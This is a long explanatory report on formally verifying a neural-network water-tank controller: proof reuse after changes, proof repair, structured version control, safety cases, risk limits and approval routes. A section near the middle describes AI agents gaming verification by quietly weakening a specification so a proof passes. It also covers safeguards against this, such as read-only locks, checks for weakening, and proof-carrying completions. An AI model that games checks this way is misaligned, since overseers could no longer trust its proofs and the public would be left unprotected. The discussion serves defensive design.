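These methods originally relied on a separate program to carry out each restructuring correctly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) removes that dependence by stating each restructuring as a theorem in the same logic as the safety proof, so the theorem prover KeYmaera X can check it with its small trusted core. A refinement of one part also extends to the whole program, so if a new pump routine refines the old one, the plant's control program with the new routine refines the version with the old one.

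Some replacements are valid only in a particular context. For example, an engineer may delete a branch that handles levels above 9 if the lines before it ensure that the level is never above 9. Prebet and Platzer's method also supports such local refinements, but the user may have to prove the condition by hand.

They also show how a change that looks harmless can go wrong. Suppose an engineer adds a bookkeeping variable c, which starts at 0. In every round, the program tests that c is 0 and then sets it to 1. No other line uses c. The test fails in the second round because c is now 1, and in this logic a failed test ends the run. The model now has no behaviour after the first round, so every safety claim about later rounds is true only because there are no later rounds. The change would have been harmless if the program had only assigned a value to c and never tested it.

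A model with no behaviour refines every other model, so engineers who change a model should also check that it still allows the behaviour they need, for example that the tank can still fill.

#### Contracts between components

A contract can confine a change to one component. A new component can replace an old one if it assumes no more about its surroundings and guarantees at least as much. Prebet and Platzer note that only part of the proof then needs updating.

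The tank's contract with the waterworks upstream shows both outcomes. Even with surges, the tank never requests more than 1 a step, so the engineers at the waterworks don't need to redo any proofs. But if they install a filter that limits deliveries to 0.95 a step, they break the contract. Before the hydrants were added, the tank's engineers could have accepted the new limit after a short proof, but now they have to refuse it because the tank needs at least 0.96.

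### Checking a changed network again

A verifier can also reuse its earlier work. Branch-and-bound divided the tank's levels into four pieces (1 to 5, 5 to 7, 7 to 8 and 8 to 9) to prove the old rule. When the engineers check the surge rule on the same pieces, three pass. The piece from 1 to 5 fails because the verifier can show only that the network pumps at least 0.75 there, while the rule may require 1. Splitting that piece at 3 lets the verifier prove the rule on both halves. The whole proof takes six checks, compared with nine for a search from the beginning.

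The same shortcut works when the rule stays the same and the network changes. Suppose developers retrain the network and obtain

u = min(1, max(0, 1.9 − 0.24x))

The check succeeds at once on all five pieces. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues built a tool called IVAN on this idea and described it in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023). IVAN starts from the splits that worked for the old network and drops those that contributed little. Compared with starting again, it was on average 2.4 times as fast on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

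Another method reuses intermediate results from a proof about the original network. The verifier stores ranges of values at an inner layer that always lead to the right output. If a compressed version of the network produces values within a suitably adjusted range at that layer, the verifier can skip checking the remaining layers. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic reported in 2022 that this made verification up to 4.1 times as fast.

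Differential verification compares two networks directly. Both versions of the tank's network pump 1 up to a level of 3.75. Above that, the new one pumps at most 0.06 less than the old one and never more. Pumping less cannot cause a spill that the old one would have avoided, and it cannot break the surge rule, which sets no minimum at those levels. For larger networks, the tool ReluDiff, published by Paulsen, Wang and Wang in 2020, tracks the difference neuron by neuron. This gives much tighter bounds than analysing each network separately and subtracting the results.

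A fourfold gain is useful to a team that retrains its controller every week, but it is little help if the network was too large for the team to complete the first proof. A network retrained from a random start may also have too little in common with the old one for the team to reuse any of the earlier proof.

### What it costs to repair a proof

The best-known figures on how much work a change takes come from seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the program that controls a computer's memory and processor. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein and colleagues reported a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. About nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Ammann notes that seL4 and similar verified components held up when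 testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

Klein and colleagues also recorded what it cost to extend the proof when the kernel changed.

| Change to seL4 | Effort to verify it again |
|---|---|
| A new call that combines a few existing calls | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the earlier proof effort |
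| A more efficient way to reply to messages, affecting less than 5% of the code | About one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort |

The number of changed lines was a poor guide to the effort required. The new replies changed little code but affected facts that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. Similarly, changing one number, the demand on the tank, affects the invariant, the shield and the refill deadline.

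When a definition changes, much of a long proof often still works, and the checker reports the steps that fail. Proof repair means fixing those steps instead of finding a new proof. AI is well suited to this because the checker rejects bad repairs. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) built such a system, APOLLO, for the proof language Lean. It uses the checker's error messages to isolate the failing parts of a proof, gives each part to automatic solvers or a language model, then reassembles and rechecks the proof. On a collection of competition problems, it raised the success rate of general-purpose models such as o4-mini from 3–7% to more than 40%.

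APOLLO repaired the models' failed proof attempts, which is easier in one respect than repairing an engineering proof after a change, because the competition problem stays fixed and any proof that passes the check proves the right theorem. When a specification changes, someone also has to decide what the new theorem should be. The seL4 figures predate this technology, and AI should lower them. Ammann is counting on this, because proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

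### Version control for models and proofs

Software teams record changes with version control tools such as Git. Each developer can work on a branch, a separate series of versions, and later merge it with the others. Git compares text line by line, which suits program code better than models.

Topos Institute's *Structure-aware version control via observational bridge types* (2024) describes one person adding a row to the bottom of a table while another adds a column at the end. Git treats the new column as a change to every line, and the two edits conflict in the new row. The only thing left to decide is what to put in the cell where the new row and column meet. *Structure-aware Version Control* uses a file's structure to avoid such needless conflicts, and proves properties of its comparison and merging algorithms in the proof assistant Agda.

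Lynch (2023) points out in *Structured Version Control for Scientific Models* that rearranging the parts of a scientific model often leaves its meaning unchanged. If somebody lists the same twenty tanks in a different order, a text comparison shows many differences even though the model means the same thing.

A structured difference records an edit in the model's own terms, such as "added a leak" or "changed the highest demand from 0.6 to 1.2". Topos Institute's *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024) recommends storing the author and the reason too. In its example, an entry records that Eve changed a constant from 3.0 to 5.0 on a Thursday because of new measurements, and links to the laboratory's log.

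#### Merges that conflict in meaning

Two edits can merge without a text conflict and still be incompatible. Suppose one engineer adds the surges to the model on one branch and proves that the tank is safe with a pump that delivers up to 1. On another branch, a colleague limits the pump to 0.9 to reduce wear and proves that the tank is safe at ordinary demand. The edits change different lines, so Git merges the branches without a warning. But in the merged model, the tank loses 0.9 in each surge and regains only 0.6 afterwards, so no controller can keep it safe.

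The only reliable way to detect this is to check the proofs again after the merge. In Ammann's plan, the system would report which constraint the merge violates instead of showing two pieces of text. For the tank, it could report that the pump delivers 0.9 but needs to deliver 0.96. The system would also keep abandoned branches so that later engineers or AI agents can see what others have tried.

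#### Incremental checking and writes with proofs

Rechecking everything after each edit would be too slow for a large system with many AI agents working on it at once. If each proof comes with a list of the definitions and results it uses, a program can find the proofs that depend on an edited item and check only those. Adding a fact is easier than changing an assumption, because the old theorems remain true, whereas a changed assumption may break any proof that uses it.

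Ammann also wants writes to be "proof-aware", meaning the database can refuse an entry without a valid proof. Every theorem in the database would then be true, provided the proof checker and the axioms are sound. To rely on a colleague's result, an engineer would need to read its statement but not its proof.

### What ARIA's teams have built

In its 2024 call for theory proposals, ARIA set the goal that a small change to one component should require only small changes to the proof certificates. In its February 2025 call, it also asked for a distributed version control system for models and specifications, and for proof checkers for several formats.

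Some of the simpler parts now work in CatColab, the Topos Institute's online editor for formal models, which Ammann includes in her reading list. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) announced in January that users could insert one model into another and test whether a Petri net can reach a given state. The developers had also moved its documents to Automerge, a system for collaboration and versioning. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) announced in June that every notebook had a time-stamped history, in which users can undo changes and jump between versions. Models of every kind in CatColab can now be parts of larger ones, and a diagram shows how the parts fit together. The June release did not add branches or merging.

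Ink & Switch, the research lab behind Automerge, is building the shared platform for ARIA's teams. *Introducing GAIOS* described a system on which the teams could combine their modelling tools, with common version control and access permissions. By then, the lab had connected a first version of the permissions but was still working on encryption and on blocking back-dated edits by people who had lost access.

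Ink & Switch's *The Buzz Around Backstitch* introduces Coln, a language and database in development for storing proofs and checking them incrementally. A related prototype, the language geolog (in a repository hosted by Obsidian Systems, 2026), checks a model's axioms automatically and lets users record changes to the model.

Structured merging has already proved useful outside mathematics. The same lab's Backstitch adds it to Godot, a program for making computer games. Git often breaks Godot project files when it merges them. At least one developer has released a game made with Backstitch. Merging game scenes is much easier than merging proofs, though, because nobody needs to show that the merged scene satisfies a theorem.

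HASH, which leads ARIA's work on interaction, offers a database that records where each piece of information came from and how it has changed. HASH itself says that the database and its other tools closely match Ammann's list of requirements.

Merges that show which constraint was violated, writes that require a proof, and incremental checking at the scale Ammann describes are still plans. Ink & Switch's *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, a request for working capital, says the programme will probably not achieve all its goals, but that the lab can deliver useful open-source components either way. For now, a water company would have to combine ordinary version control with scripts that run the proofs after every change.

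### A procedure for changes

The engineers at the tank first record the reason for the change. They enter the new limits on demand, the fire brigade's report and the name of the person who accepted it. If a later report shows that surges last four steps, their successors will know which number to revise and whom to ask.

They then look for everything that depended on the old limit. For the tank, this includes the invariant, the shield's lower limit, the refill deadline, the backup controller and the runtime monitor. Topos Institute gives the example of a rocket designer who assumes that a fin is rigid. If the fin turns out to bend, the designer has to repeat every calculation that used the assumption, which is hard if nobody recorded the assumption.

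The backup and the monitor are easy to forget. A backup that pumps only 0.6 when the level is below 5 cannot restore the reserve after a surge when ordinary demand is at its highest, so repeated surges will empty the tank. The version that pumps 1 when the level is below 3 remains safe. The old monitor would raise an alarm at every surge, so the new one has to count steps to report a fourth surge step in a row or a surge that returns after only one ordinary step.

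Starting the new checks with realisability saves time. Before anyone spends a week trying to train a controller, this check shows that none can meet the old refill deadline. After the operator relaxes the deadline, the engineers prove the new invariant and check the network, the shield and the backup against it.

Next, the team replays old counterexamples. It should keep every run that exposed a fault, including the hot spell, the leak and the fire that took the tank from 1.5 to 0.9. The controller must handle these demands wherever the new model allows them, and the specification must reject every run that people previously judged bad. The team should also keep the failure of the rule u ≥ 2.2 − x, because the next engineer may make the same mistake.

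Someone who did not make the change then reviews it. The reviewer should see the structured difference, the reason for the change, the list of proofs the engineers rechecked, and a few runs that only just pass or fail. Some changes also need a regulator's consent before they take effect.

The changeover needs its own plan because the old rule allowed levels down to 1, so the tank may be at 1.1 on the day the hydrants open. The operator has to fill it to at least 1.6 first, which takes at most two steps at full power.

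### When someone quietly weakens the specification

After the hydrants open, the old proof fails, and the engineers are under pressure to make it succeed. They can add a reserve. They can also change a single number in the specification:

G (0.4 ≤ x ≤ 9)

A tank that starts at 1 meets this requirement, because a surge at full power lowers it to 0.4 and the next two steps bring it back to at least 1.2. The proof is correct, but the outlet pipe still sucks in air when the level drops that low. Setting the highest demand back to 0.6 in the model, or redefining "level" as the average over the last ten steps, would also allow a correct proof without protecting the pipe. A database that accepts only proven entries would store each of these results.

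Weakening a requirement is sometimes right. The operator had to relax the refill deadline because nobody could meet it, and the person responsible for the water supply understood what the town was giving up and agreed to the change. A weakening is dangerous when the person who needs the proof to succeed makes it alone or hides it among many harmless edits.

AI agents make this more likely, because an agent that has to produce a successful proof can often edit a formula more easily than it can improve a controller. An agent can also weaken a specification by accident when it tries to repair a formula it has misread. A related danger is that AI-written specifications can repeat the mistakes of the programs they are meant to test, as some did in Wang and colleagues' experiments with ordinary software.

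The simplest safeguard is to let the agent read the specification but not change it. Topos Institute's proposal for version control includes a lock that lets everyone see a part of a file but only a named person edit it. The lock has to cover the assumptions and definitions too. In 2024 such a lock was a research idea that no existing proof assistant could fully express, but ordinary file permissions give much of the same protection.

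Another approach takes the choice of requirement away from the agent. The newsletter *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a method called proof-carrying code completions. Before a language model's code may call a dangerous function, such as one that deletes files, a program mechanically derives the condition that must hold, and the language model must prove that it does. The user never has to write a formula, and the model cannot choose an easier condition. For a pump, the dangerous function would be the command that sets its speed, and the condition would be the surge rule. People still have to write the rule and decide which functions are dangerous.

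An agent can propose changes to a specification on a branch. Ink & Switch's *AI bots in version control* demonstrates this for ordinary documents. The bot's edits appear as highlighted suggestions, a person accepts some or all of them, and the history shows which edits came from the bot.

A program can also check whether each edit weakens the specification by testing whether the new version implies the old one. For example, the new formula G (0.4 ≤ x ≤ 9) does not imply the old formula G (1 ≤ x ≤ 9), and the program can show the operator a run that only the new one accepts, such as one in which the level falls to 0.5. The test should compare complete guarantees, including their assumptions, because narrowing an assumption also weakens a guarantee.

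The program should always compare the new version with the last one that a person approved. Otherwise ten edits that each look too small to matter could lower the limit from 1 to 0.4, by 0.06 at a time. For some formulas the program will run out of time before it finds an answer. The engineers should then treat the edit as a weakening and have a person decide.

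## Deciding whether a safeguarded system may be deployed

The engineers have revised the tank's evidence to account for the new hydrants, and an official must now decide whether the neural network may run the pump. The official did not build the controller and has no time to redo the proof. A complete application contains eight items.

| Item | For the tank | A reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The water equation, with surges in demand of up to 1.2 | It leaves out leaks |
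| Assumptions | A surge lasts at most three steps, and the pump can deliver at least 0.96 | No named person has accepted them |
| Specification | The level stays between 1 and 9 | Someone lowered a limit last month and gave no reason |
| Certificate | A bound on the chance of leaving the limits | It covers a day, but the approval would last a year |
| Independent check | A second team ran a different checker on the same files | The same team wrote the controller |
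| Test evidence | Trials of the real pump and sensor, and replays of old failures | Every test was a simulation |
| Monitoring plan | An alarm on the fourth surge step, and someone to answer it | Nobody is on duty at night |
| Proof that the running program is the verified one | Matching fingerprints of the network file | The supplier updated the software after the check |

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. The verifier records the hash of the network it checked, and the pump's computer reports the hash of the network it loads. Someone could tamper with that computer to make it report the wrong hash, so critical systems often use a protected chip to sign the report. Comparing hashes doesn't check the compiled code or rounding, so the engineers have to cover those separately.

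A regulator who took no part in the verification needs good reason to believe that a vendor's proof applies to the product the vendor sells. Ammann counts providing that reason among the open problems of the ARIA programme.

### The safety case

A safety case combines the eight items into one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Engineers start the case when development begins and keep it up to date until they decommission the system.

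The tank's main claim is that the controller is safe enough for this town. It depends on four smaller claims:

- In the model, the chance of leaving the limits is at most 8.86 × 10⁻⁶ a year.
- The town and the equipment stay within the model's assumptions, except with a probability of 10⁻³ a year.
- If an assumption does fail, someone dies at most one time in ten.
- The program in the pump's computer is the one the verifier checked.

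Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation. Each claim is a box with lines to the claims or evidence that support it. A diamond marks a claim that nobody has supported yet. In the tank's diagram, the certificate supports only the claim about the model.

The 10⁻³ needs an argument of its own. Suppose the engineers arrive at it like this:

| What may go wrong | Estimated probability per year |
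|---|---|
| A surge lasts more than three steps | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The pump wears below 0.96 before anyone notices | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The level sensor sticks and the monitor misses it | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Someone loads a different program | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

These are judgements, and the list leaves out anything the engineers did not think of.

People who write a safety case usually want the system to be approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for some 30 years. A reviewer of the tank's case should therefore spend most of the time looking for a fifth row to add to that table.

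### How much risk is acceptable

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides risks into three bands. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. Operators must reduce risks between these limits until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a rule that comes from statute and court rulings.

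HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, says that operators must follow established good practice whatever their calculations show. They then list what more they could do to reduce the risk and explain why they have not done it. Cost is a valid reason only if it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and multiplied the benefit by a factor of at least 1. The factor rises with the level of risk, and an inspector may also raise it if there is a hospital nearby. The guidance mentions 10 as a suggested maximum.

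A controller can therefore meet its limit and still fail under ALARP if the operator ignored a cheap improvement. A verifier can establish that a risk is below 10⁻⁵, but somebody still has to assess how much further another £2,000 would reduce it.

#### Accidents that kill many people

Limits for individuals do not distinguish between a hundred separate deaths and one accident that kills a hundred people. Regulators use F-N curves for that. N is a number of deaths, and F is how often an accident kills at least that many. HSE's criterion is that an accident killing 50 or more people should happen less than once in 5,000 years at any one major industrial site. Its inspectors extended this point to other sizes of accident by assuming a slope of −1 on a logarithmic chart, which gives

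F(N) ≤ 0.01 / N per year

At the limit, a site may have an accident that kills at least one person once in 100 years, and one that kills at least 100 people once in 10,000 years. With a slope of −2 through the same starting point, the limit for the larger accident would be once in a million years. The slope expresses how much worse a society considers one large disaster than many small ones, and no proof can decide that. HSE's guidance notes that research has questioned building this aversion to large disasters into the formula.

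Engineers can turn an F-N curve into a specification by writing one probability bound for each size of accident. They then need a model of the people who would be affected, but the tank's model includes only water.

#### Setting the limit first

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that society must set the acceptable failure rate through public deliberation before anyone certifies the system. The rate and the reasons for it then go on the record, where the people affected can challenge the rate. The paper compares this to the industrial standard IEC 61508, under which engineers choose a safety integrity level before they start the design.

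For the tank, it matters whether the town sets its limit before or after the engineers calculate their bound. If the engineers obtain a bound of 8.86 × 10⁻⁶ and the town then announces a limit of 10⁻⁵, nobody can tell whether the limit reflects what residents accept or what the engineers could prove. The limit is also demanding. 10⁻⁵ a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ an hour, which is near the strict end of the range that IEC 61508 allows at its strictest level for equipment in continuous use, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour.

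### ARIA's work on who decides

ARIA wanted the people affected by a system to have a say in these limits. In an October 2024 call for proposals, it offered £3.4 million over up to 18 months for work on sociotechnical integration, meaning how the technology fits into law, politics and public life. It sought the bargaining tools that Dalrymple had planned and ways for diverse groups to deliberate about specifications and acceptable risks. It also sought ways to find out a society's F-N curve, so that officials could use it in deciding whether to deploy. A further £1 million for studying effects on society was due to follow around late 2026.

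ARIA's list of funded teams names six. Two have published technical results that bear directly on the decision about the tank.

#### Collective consent

Markus Brill's team works on social choice, the theory of combining many people's preferences into one decision. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to, leaving the final choice among them for later. One of their examples is which actions an autonomous energy grid may take without human approval. Each person ranks the options and says which ones they find acceptable.

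An option can fail for three reasons: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better option exists. A simple approval threshold addresses only the first. To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt an older voting rule. A group that makes up a share s of all voters can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and the members all prefer more than a share 1 − s of the options to it.

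Suppose 100 households consider ten ways of running the tank, and 30 of them live on a hill where the pressure drops first. Those 30 can block an option if they all reject it and all prefer at least eight others. This lets them block the two options they like least, even if the other 70 households approve of both, but not any others they dislike.

The blocking power depends on how many options are on the list, and therefore on who writes it. If the operator adds ten slightly different versions of the option the hill households like least, the list has 20 options and the households can block only five, so six of the eleven versions survive. A town that used this rule would need to control the list of options as carefully as the vote.

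Under the rule Dong and colleagues prefer, a minority's power to block an option depends on how many voters accept that option. The rule meets all three principles when combined with a test for clearly better options. In five datasets, including political elections and ethical judgements about AI, rules that lack one of the protections in theory also failed to provide it in practice.

#### Proofs about secret controllers

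A vendor may refuse to show its controller to a regulator. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the leads of ARIA's Birmingham team, applies such proofs to temporal logic.

The vendor first publishes the specification, a certificate and a commitment, which is a code that hides the system but fits only that system. The certificate gives each state a number that limits how many more times a forbidden event can occur. The number must never rise and must fall each time the event occurs, so the event cannot recur forever. The vendor then proves that the hidden system obeys these rules.

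Berrang and colleagues' general method handled systems with up to about 4,000 states within two hours. A second method, for systems built from linear rules, reached about two million states. The examples were communication protocols and a scheduling program, all much simpler than a water network with neural controllers. Berrang and colleagues warn that the public specification or certificate may reveal the system, and they leave that problem to the user.

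*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), from Yale and outside the ARIA programme, does the same for neural networks. The owner of a hidden network with 2.9 million parameters can prove in five minutes that small changes to one input do not change the network's answer, and an auditor can check the proof in ten seconds. An earlier system for a related property could handle only about 100 parameters. But like the proofs about image classifiers, each proof covers only one input and those close to it.

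With either method, the official still has to make sure that the pump runs the committed program, because the commitment identifies a program but can't show which one is installed.

#### The other four teams

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI and his co-authors. They argue that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit the people the agents work for. A pump controller built this way would refuse to take more water from a river than its owner's licence allows. Engineers can write that limit as a formula, but many laws depend on words such as "reasonable", which are harder to formalise.

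The AI & Democracy Foundation's *Adoption* page describes two ARIA projects, one on public deliberation about formal safety specifications and one on democratic accountability inside AI organisations. The foundation also offers an example guide for organisations that want to commission a deliberation, and has published *D-Corps* (2026), a related work by Gabadou, Devine and Thorburn.

Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute lead a project on formal models of society. They co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which argues that AI systems and the institutions around them must be jointly aligned with people's values. The Centre for Future Generations took on work on the governance of AI research organisations, and has since moved its advanced AI programme to a new organisation, Arq.

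None of these publications reports a case in which a community set a numerical risk limit and engineers then verified a controller against it. Trying this would be the most useful test of ARIA's plan, and a single water company could do it.

### Go or no-go

Suppose the regulator caps the risk of death at 10⁻⁵ a year for the most exposed person, a patient who needs dialysis at the hospital. The certificate bounds the chance of leaving the limits at 8.86 × 10⁻⁶ a year, in a model that includes random pump trips. The controller would meet the cap even if every such violation killed the patient.

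But the certificate covers only the years in which the assumptions hold. They fail with a probability of 10⁻³ a year, and one failure in ten is fatal, which adds 10⁻⁴:

8.86 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³ × 0.1 ≈ 1.09 × 10⁻⁴

This risk is almost eleven times the limit and slightly above 1 in 10,000, the most HSE thinks a member of the public should face, so the system may not be deployed.

| Change | Risk per year | Decision |
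|---|---|---|
| A better certificate, with a bound of zero | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ | No-go |
| Valves that cut off the hydrants after three steps | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | No-go |
| A reserve tank at the hospital that works 99 times in 100 | 1.09 × 10⁻⁶ | Go |

More work on the proof would be wasted here. The valves remove the largest cause of assumption failures, but the other three remain. The hospital's reserve tank reduces the harm whatever the cause, including causes nobody has listed.

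The approval then depends on the reserve. If it works only nine times in ten, the risk is 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ and the system narrowly misses approval. The reserve also has to be independent of the town's supply. If it holds six hours of water and a burst main takes a day to repair, it will be empty when the patient needs it. The approval is less sensitive to the engineers' rough estimates of how often the assumptions fail. They could fail nearly ten times as often as estimated before the total risk exceeded the limit.

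The operator now has to show that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. If 20 patients face a risk of 1.09 × 10⁻⁶ a year for 20 years, the expected number of deaths is 0.00044, and preventing them is worth about £720 at HSE's 2008 value. Even if that amount is multiplied by 10, the operator need not spend more than £7,200 to remove the risk. Another level sensor for £500 might still be worth buying, but a second pump would not.

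### What testing alone could support

The calculation is the same as for the autonomous car's failure-free miles. Showing with 95% confidence that the tank meets a failure limit of 10⁻⁵ a year takes about 300,000 independent tank-years without a failure. A company with 1,000 identical tanks would have to run them for 300 years. A single failure during the trial would raise the requirement to about 474,000 tank-years, even if the tank met the limit and failed by chance.

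Simulation is much faster. Simulating the tank for 300,000 years in hourly steps takes 2.6 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can run in minutes. For a model this small, simulation could come close to replacing the certificate if every uncertainty has a probability. However, the simulated town always follows the model's assumptions, so a perfect record over 300,000 simulated years would support the term of 8.86 × 10⁻⁶ but not the 10⁻⁴.

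Records could not establish the 10⁻³ figure either, because that would take 3,000 years without a broken assumption. But the figure combines separate claims about a pump, a sensor and a fire brigade, and the official can question each one. For example, engineers can measure how fast pumps wear.

### Approval routes in late 2026

#### Aviation

Formal proof counts toward certification most clearly in aviation. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has a 2011 supplement on formal methods, DO-333. An applicant can use formal analysis to meet some of the standard's verification objectives, including some that others meet by testing. The applicant must show that the method is sound, justify every assumption, and still run tests on the actual hardware. Airbus had used proofs in place of some unit tests for the A380 before DO-333 was published.

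This credit is hard to claim for a neural network. The existing standards require developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and a network's weights do not correspond to individual requirements. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a 2021 review of the standards, explains why they cannot be reliably used for AI. A shield or a backup controller is ordinary code, though, so a developer can get it approved under the existing rules and use it to stop the network from breaking the limits.

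SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a standard for machine learning (ARP6983/ED-324). In August 2025, they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025), but in early December 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A separate report on reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027. Many trained controllers learn this way, so the standard's first edition may give their developers little guidance.

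The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and EASA has left more autonomous systems for later. In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied how formal methods could support the approval of a neural network, so the agency has some familiarity with this kind of evidence.

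#### Road vehicles

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It lists many hazards and topics that the case must address but sets no threshold for acceptable risk. How much a proof counts depends on how the safety case uses it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, also calls for a structured argument about the safety of AI in vehicles, and formal verification is one of several methods that can support that argument. ISO 26262, the older standard for vehicle electronics, recommends but does not require formal verification at its two highest levels of risk.

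The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027. This target is easy to explain to the public but hard to write as a formula, because someone has to decide what a careful driver would do in situations such as an icy junction. Developers can prove that a vehicle meets parts of the target, such as a minimum following distance, but will need driving data for the rest.

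#### Medical devices

Medical device manufacturers normally follow ISO 14971, which requires them to set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended safety cases for infusion pumps since 2014. The safety case for an insulin pump could include a proof that the dose never exceeds a limit, but no rule fixes how many tests or clinical trials the proof would replace. The patient's body is also the hardest part to model, and clinical evidence is the usual way to learn about it.

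#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act lists safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity among its high-risk uses. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws to 2 August 2028. Suppliers will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, provide for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The Act does not give formal proof any special status, though a certificate would be strong evidence of robustness.

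It is debatable whether the tank's network counts as a safety component. The Act's preamble describes such components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. A water supply can't function without something to control its pumps, so an AI-based shield might fall under the strict rules while the main controller did not. The supplier of a high-risk AI system for water supply normally assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. Cars and aircraft largely fall under their own laws.

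### Approving later changes

Developers who retrain a controller every month cannot wait a year for each approval. The FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

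Formal verification suits such plans because the acceptance test can be exact. An insulin pump manufacturer could propose to retrain the dosing network on new data and release it only if the verifier proves that it stays within the same limits in the same model. If the manufacturer later wants to sell an adult pump for children, the plan would not cover that change, because different patients require different assumptions.

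The AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that alters the system's purpose, or one that affects compliance and that the supplier did not plan for in the original assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the supplier set out in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

For the tank, such a plan would cover retraining the network and checking it against the same surge rule. It would not cover the hydrants, which doubled the highest demand and forced the operator to relax the refill deadline. A successful proof was not enough in that case because people had to accept a new risk. A sensible plan therefore lets developers change the controller as long as the model, the assumptions and the specification stay fixed, and sends any change that weakens the guarantee back to the official.

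### Staged release and withdrawal

The operator can start by letting the network recommend actions while the old controller runs the pump. This reveals faulty sensor connections and absurd recommendations, but the network receives only the levels that the old controller produces. Next, the network could run the pump in the daytime, with a shield that keeps the level between 3 and 8 and an operator on site. Night operation and the full range of levels would follow.

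Three months without a failure support only the claim that failures happen less than about 12 times a year, so no staged release can confirm a limit of 10⁻⁵. A staged release is useful for testing the assumptions. For example, the official learns more from seeing demand reach 1.3 in the first month than from any number of uneventful days.

Even one broken assumption should lead to a suspension. Suppose the official thinks there is a 90% chance that the probability of an assumption failing is 10⁻³ a year, and a 10% chance that it is 10⁻¹. If one fails in the first year, the official's confidence in the lower figure should drop to about 8%. The monitoring plan should therefore list such failures in advance and name the person who can suspend the approval. Otherwise the operator may argue afterwards that the failure was a fluke.

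| Field | Who can stop a system after approval |
|---|---|
| Aviation | The aviation authority can ground an aircraft type or withdraw its certificate |
| Self-driving cars in the UK | The government can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation under the 2024 Act |
| Medical devices in the US | The FDA can withdraw approval and order a recall |
| High-risk AI in the EU | National authorities can order a supplier to correct or withdraw a system |

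Stopping a pump controller also requires something to take its place. If the company has dismissed the people who used to run the tank and let the backup controller fall out of date, the official can legally withdraw approval but can't do so safely. A yearly drill in which the backup runs the tank for a day helps keep safe withdrawal possible.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that, for general-purpose frontier AI, the UK lacks defined thresholds for acceptable risk, evidence of safety before release, and the power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risk is acceptable. ARIA's plan is compatible with this if citizens' deliberations advise ministers, but under the committee's approach a local panel could not set a binding limit by itself.

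### Independent assessors

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer does much of its own assessment. The American aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. The aircraft had software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would react correctly within seconds if the software acted by mistake. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The decisive error was this assumption about the software's surroundings. A proof rests on such assumptions without testing them, and an outsider is more likely to question them.

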